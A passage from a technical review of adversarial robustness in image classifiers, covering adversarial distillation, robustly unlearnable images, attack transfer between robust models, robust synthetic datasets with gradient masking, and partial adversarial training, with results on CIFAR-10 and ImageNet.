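Their remedy weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and 2.3 if ten classes share it equally. The method takes almost no extra computation because it doesn't need to attack the teacher. With the record model as teacher, the ResNet-18 student reached 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier distillation method. With a version of the much weaker Chen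 teacher, the student reached 52.69%, so the weaker teacher was still the better choice even with the weighting.

#### Images the student can't learn

The lack of transferable examples describes the failure but does not fully explain it. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, look for the cause in particular training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models in six ways and found 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images that none of the models learned to classify robustly. They call such images robustly unlearnable for that network. There were 8,979 for the smaller MobileNetV2 and only 1,559 for a WideResNet-34-10.

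Suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of 50% on one of these images. With two classes, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher also gives 50%, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If the teacher gives 99.9%, training keeps pushing the student's probability towards 99.9%. The student can't use the feature that makes the teacher so confident, so the only way to raise its probability is to memorise noise in that image. An attacker can later exploit the student's sensitivity to such noise.

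Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network and artificial data. Each input contains noise and one of two robust features, u or v. The student can detect u but not v. Both teachers are confident on inputs with u. On inputs with v, the good teacher is completely uncertain and the bad one is confident. The student learns u from either teacher. With the good teacher, its robust error on new inputs containing u goes to zero. With the bad teacher, the noise the student memorised overpowers u, and the error is at least about 50%, no better than guessing.

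The theorem states the mechanism clearly but is a poor model of a real network. The proof constrains the student's weights so that they can't respond to v. Attacks during training can change only the part of the input that holds the feature, and the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with the square of the number of training examples. The theorem also allows only a few unlearnable inputs, while for ResNet-18 they make up a tenth of CIFAR-10.

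The experiments on real images fit the theory better than these assumptions suggest. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, students of a confident teacher became much less robust, while students of an uncertain teacher stayed about the same. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods and found that the choice of teacher made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack when their teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images was 0.059, and 50.59% when it was 1.882.

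These scores are from the final epoch, and stopping early would reduce the gap. The students of the confident teacher had lost 7.23 points since their best epoch, while the others had lost only 0.53. Adding these losses back to the PGD-20 scores raises the averages to about 49.7% and 55.5%, which shrinks the gap from 12.5 points to about 6. Roughly half the gap therefore comes from overfitting that a developer could avoid by keeping the best checkpoint.

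This explanation restores part of the capacity account, because a small student does have limits that a large teacher lacks. But those limits do harm only if the teacher is confident on images the student can't learn. A developer can check for this before distillation by adversarially training one reference model, collecting the images it fails to learn, and measuring each candidate teacher's entropy on them. Both papers come from the same two researchers and use many of the same teachers, so other researchers still need to test the check.

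### Shared weaknesses

The theorem and the experiments both suggest that distillation works best between models that share some weaknesses. The good teacher in the theorem is uncertain about exactly what the student cannot detect, and the effective teachers in the experiments are those whose outputs change under attacks on the student.

Robust models seem to share weaknesses even when one wasn't trained to imitate the other. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how well attacks transfer between ImageNet models, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Adversarially trained models averaged 48.09% accuracy on examples made to attack ordinary models, but only 13.16% on examples made to attack other adversarially trained models.

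The 16/255 limit exaggerates the effect because, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, changes that large can damage an image enough to confuse many models, whether or not the models have anything in common. At 4/255, examples made for one of four robust classifiers fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, so the transfer rate was around a fifth of the direct rate. For a comparable attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, the transfer rate was 2.8% and the direct rate was 100%. Robust models thus have far fewer weaknesses than ordinary models, but share a larger fraction of them.

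The overlap can be larger on CIFAR-10. Zi and colleagues attacked a separately trained robust ResNet-50 at 8/255 and gave the resulting images to their RSLAD student. These images, made without access to the student, lowered its accuracy from 83.38% to 64.11%. Attacking the student directly lowered it to 54.24%, so the transferred images caused about two-thirds of the accuracy loss of a direct attack.

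A distilled student seems more likely than these models to share its teacher's weaknesses, because it is trained to match the teacher's outputs or representation. None of these studies reports how many adversarial examples made for a teacher also fool its student. Until someone measures this, a developer shouldn't count a student as an independent backup for its teacher, or several students of one teacher as independent of each other. The risk is greatest with a teacher downloaded from a public leaderboard, since an attacker can download it too.

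## Experiments that try to pass robustness through training data alone

A robust teacher has to be available whenever a new student trains. A robust dataset would be easier to share, because anyone could train any network on it with ordinary software and no attacks. (The synthetic images in earlier sections don't offer this, since researchers used them together with adversarial training.)

The idea depends on the hypothesis that ordinary models are fragile because they rely partly on faint patterns like those Prach and Lampert found in CIFAR-10. If robust models are robust because they rely on sturdier patterns, ordinary training on a dataset in which only the sturdier patterns predict the label should produce a robust model.

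### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0$$

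It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the threat model allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose two features each have an average agreement of 0.4. If an attacker can lower the first by at most 0.1, its agreement stays at 0.3 or above, so it is robust. If the attacker can lower the second by 1, its agreement falls to −0.6 and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not favor the first feature, because both are equally helpful on clean images.

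To test whether non-robust features help with classification, Ilyas and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random new label. They then perturbed each image, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, until an ordinary model assigned it that label. To a person, the result might be, for example, a frog labelled "truck". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned classes.

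### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 from a robust model

The main experiment tried to remove such patterns from the training set:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps and a Euclidean limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as the starting point.
3. Change the starting image over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust model's representation of it is as close as possible to its representation of x.
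4. Store the result with the label of x.

Step 3 minimises

$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

where g is the robust model's representation and x_r is the rebuilt image. Anything the robust model ignores should stay as it was in the starting image. A rebuilt frog may have started as a truck and may still contain faint truck patterns, but across the whole dataset these patterns occur equally often with every label, so they predict nothing. This assumes that the gradient steps leave the ignored features alone, which the method can't guarantee.

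The table shows accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set under PGD attacks with Euclidean limits of 0.25 and 0.5. An attack with a limit of 0.5 could change every colour value by about 2.3/255, so these attacks are milder than the usual ones, which can change every value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
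| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| The same, with noise as the starting point | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

Ordinary training on images rebuilt from the robust model produced a good deal of apparent robustness, while training on images rebuilt from an ordinary model produced none, so the effect came from the source model, not the rebuilding itself. At a perturbation limit of 0.5, the network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one. Some of the loss came from overfitting and some from a mismatch between rebuilt and real images. At a limit of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on real test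 images.

The dataset also takes a lot of computation to make. If a gradient step takes as much computation as two forward passes, running 1,000 steps on each of 50,000 images takes the equivalent of 100 million forward passes. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes the equivalent of 85 million for 100 epochs, and it has to be done first to produce the robust model. The approach can only save computation if many networks train on the same rebuilt images.

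### Datasets optimised for robustness

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to make a robust dataset without a robust model. Their method, adv-KIP, adjusts the training images directly to reduce the error under attack. This would normally mean retraining a network after every adjustment. They avoided it with kernel regression, which predicts labels from a measure of similarity K between images:

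$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X)^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

X denotes the training images and Y their labels. When K is a neural tangent kernel, the formula describes the predictions of an infinitely wide network after training. Each round of adv-KIP samples some real images, attacks them with PGD against the current predictor, and adjusts X and Y to reduce the error on the attacked images.

Ordinary networks trained on the finished images looked extremely robust under PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues then tested these networks with AutoAttack. They also built a new version of Ilyas and colleagues' dataset, using a robust model trained for the usual pixel-wise threat model, and tested networks trained on it. Each cell in the table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent on clean images, under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

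| Network | adv-KIP images | Images rebuilt from a robust model | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 72.10 / 67.03 / 0.00 | 59.15 / 52.91 / 0.00 | 58.07 / 31.49 / 26.18 |
| AlexNet | 68.87 / 49.06 / 0.89 | 51.62 / 25.64 / 0.02 | 44.35 / 24.41 / 18.95 |
| VGG11 | 74.88 / 53.18 / 0.27 | 61.59 / 34.64 / 0.40 | 69.69 / 24.88 / 24.09 |
| ResNet20 | 81.53 / 0.20 / 0.00 | 66.29 / 7.35 / 0.00 | 73.95 / 39.17 / 35.35 |

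The small network trained with adv-KIP images kept 66.33% accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD attack with the cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy was 0.00% under the PGD version whose loss is unaffected by the scale of the logits, 0.00% under FAB, and 0.03% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Adversarial examples were therefore easy to find, and only attacks that followed the cross-entropy gradient missed them.

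This is gradient masking through overconfidence, as in the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined. The small network assigned a probability close to 1 to its predicted class on nearly every test image. Its gradients shrank towards zero on the images it classified correctly and grew very large on those it misclassified. Its accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had reached zero. Further training could hardly improve the fit, but it could still make the logits larger.

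#### What remained at smaller limits

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had published, using almost exactly the original Euclidean limits, and found a little robustness. Under AutoAttack, VGG11 kept 26.33% accuracy at a limit of 0.25 and 6.94% at 0.5. The other three networks kept 7 to 10% at 0.25 and less than 1% at 0.5. The best adv-KIP result was 31.41% at 0.25, also with VGG11.

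Tsilivis and colleagues say these findings overturn the earlier claim that ordinary training on a robust dataset can be a real defence. Their evidence is strong against the dataset but weaker against the original ResNet-50, which they did not test. They chose each network's learning rate by accuracy under PGD, a method that can favour networks that mask their gradients. Their small network had 63.73% accuracy under PGD at 0.5 on the published dataset, about three times the original ResNet-50's 21.85%, so masking probably affected the original much less.

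Ilyas and colleagues had also tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the logits directly and still works when the probabilities round to 1. Neither lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. Some of the 48% robust accuracy at 0.25 may therefore be real, and running AutoAttack on that ResNet-50 would show whether it is. Even so, a dataset that makes only some networks robust would be of little use to someone training a different one.

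Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also questioned the theory in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, on robust features without adversarial training. The encoders were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Non-robust features, which work well for a classifier trained on labels, were of little use in contrastive learning and two other kinds of self-supervised training. How useful or robust a feature is therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as on the data.

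### Robustness in very small synthetic datasets

Most newer work on robust data is in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. This is a different technique from distilling a teacher model into a student. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) calls adversarial robustness a relatively underexplored part of the field. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) reports that a model trained on one synthetic CIFAR-10 image per class withstood FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

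*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results. Its method, C²R, attacks images while making the synthetic set and concentrates on those where the correct class has the smallest lead under attack. It also pulls each image's representation towards that of its attacked copy and away from those of other classes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

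| Synthetic images per class | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.04% | 24.10% | 21.20% | 17.60% | 13.36% |
| 10 | 48.31% | 30.56% | 18.95% | 6.38% | 2.31% |
| 50 | 64.73% | 40.67% | 22.49% | 8.67% | 3.56% |

At 2/255, AutoAttack lowered these networks' accuracy by only 3 to 10 points more than PGD did, so they don't show the total collapse that Tsilivis and colleagues found. But they are only slightly robust, since their accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 was at most 4.17% even under PGD.

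With 50 images per class, little of this robustness seems to come from the robust design. D⁴M, which makes synthetic images with a diffusion model and has no robustness objective, scored 43.00% at 1/255, 21.77% at 2/255 and 3.50% at 4/255. C²R has a clear advantage only when the synthetic set is tiny. With one image per class, it scored 13.36% at 4/255, compared with 1.93% for D⁴M, but C²R's clean accuracy of 35% is too low for most uses.

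### Attacking only part of the training set

Robustness spreads much better within a dataset if the model faces at least some attacks as it learns. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, divided the training images into a set A, which they attacked, and a set B, which they never attacked. The network trained on both at once:

$$\min_\theta\; w_A\sum_{(x,y)\in A}\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;+\;w_B\sum_{(x,y)\in B}L(\theta,x,y)$$

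The weights w_A and w_B were both 1 unless stated otherwise. The split was fixed in advance, whereas the time-saving methods described earlier may eventually attack any image.

In the first experiment, A contained a single CIFAR-10 class. The network was a ResNet-18, the training attack was PGD-7 with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, and the test was AutoAttack at the same limit. The table shows the two hardest, one moderately hard class and the two easiest.

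| Attacked class | Robust accuracy on that class | Average on the nine other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 37.8% |
| Dog | 61% | 34.9% |
| Bird | 80% | 34.3% |
| Truck | 92% | 21.9% |
| Car | 94% | 17.1% |

Without any attacks in training, robust accuracy was close to 0% for every class. Attacking only the cat images gave the other nine classes about half of the roughly 72% robust accuracy they had when the researchers attacked all the images.

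A class's difficulty predicted how much robustness it passed to other classes better than its similarity to them did. Trucks had 35% robust accuracy when the attacks in training were on cars, but 53% when they were on cats and 56% when they were on birds. Losch and colleagues measured difficulty by the entropy of an ordinary classifier's predictions, averaged over its training, and classes with higher entropy generally passed on more robustness. When A contained several classes, choosing the hardest ones first worked better than choosing at random on CIFAR-10, until A contained eight of the ten classes. On 200 ImageNet classes, choosing at random worked about as well.

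#### Half the images

Splitting by image worked better than splitting by class, presumably because every class then has some attacked examples. With half the images in A, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200 ImageNet classes came very close to that of full adversarial training. By the count used earlier, this reduces the average computation per image from 17 forward passes to 10.

The easiest images were a poor choice for A, but the hardest were no better than a random selection. This counts against the idea that images near the decision boundary contribute most to robustness. Losch and colleagues suggest that variety matters more.

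They also tested whether the robustness would transfer to a new dataset by freezing the network's representation and training a small new classifier on the target data. When they attacked only 10 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8%. Raising w_A to 9, which gave the 10 attacked classes as much total weight as the other 90, increased it to 30%. Larger weights increased it further, even though they lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the unattacked CIFAR-100 classes. When they used such weights and chose what to attack by image instead of by class, attacking 30% of the source data gave nearly as much robustness on CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 and a dataset of flowers as attacking all of it.

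#### Why some attacks are needed

At a Euclidean limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the gap between the two approaches is large, though the comparison is rough because the networks and training recipes differ. The best network that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on the published dataset of rebuilt images had 6.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. Attacking only cars during training, the least helpful class, gave about 25% over all ten classes, and attacking only cats gave about 39%.

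The likely reason is that, as with RRM, a loss on unattacked images doesn't directly limit how the model reacts to small changes. Carefully selecting the images can remove fragile patterns that researchers know how to find, but a new network may pick up others. Adv-KIP uses attacks against the kernel predictor while making the images, but not against the network that later trains on them.

In partial adversarial training, each attack targets the network's current weights. When the network starts to rely on a fragile pattern in a cat photograph, the next attack can exploit that pattern and raise the loss, so training makes the network less sensitive to it. Trucks and birds also become harder to attack because most of the same weights process them. But attacks on cats don't exploit fragile patterns that the network uses only for trucks, which may be why attacking cats alone gives the other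 classes only about half the robustness of full adversarial training.
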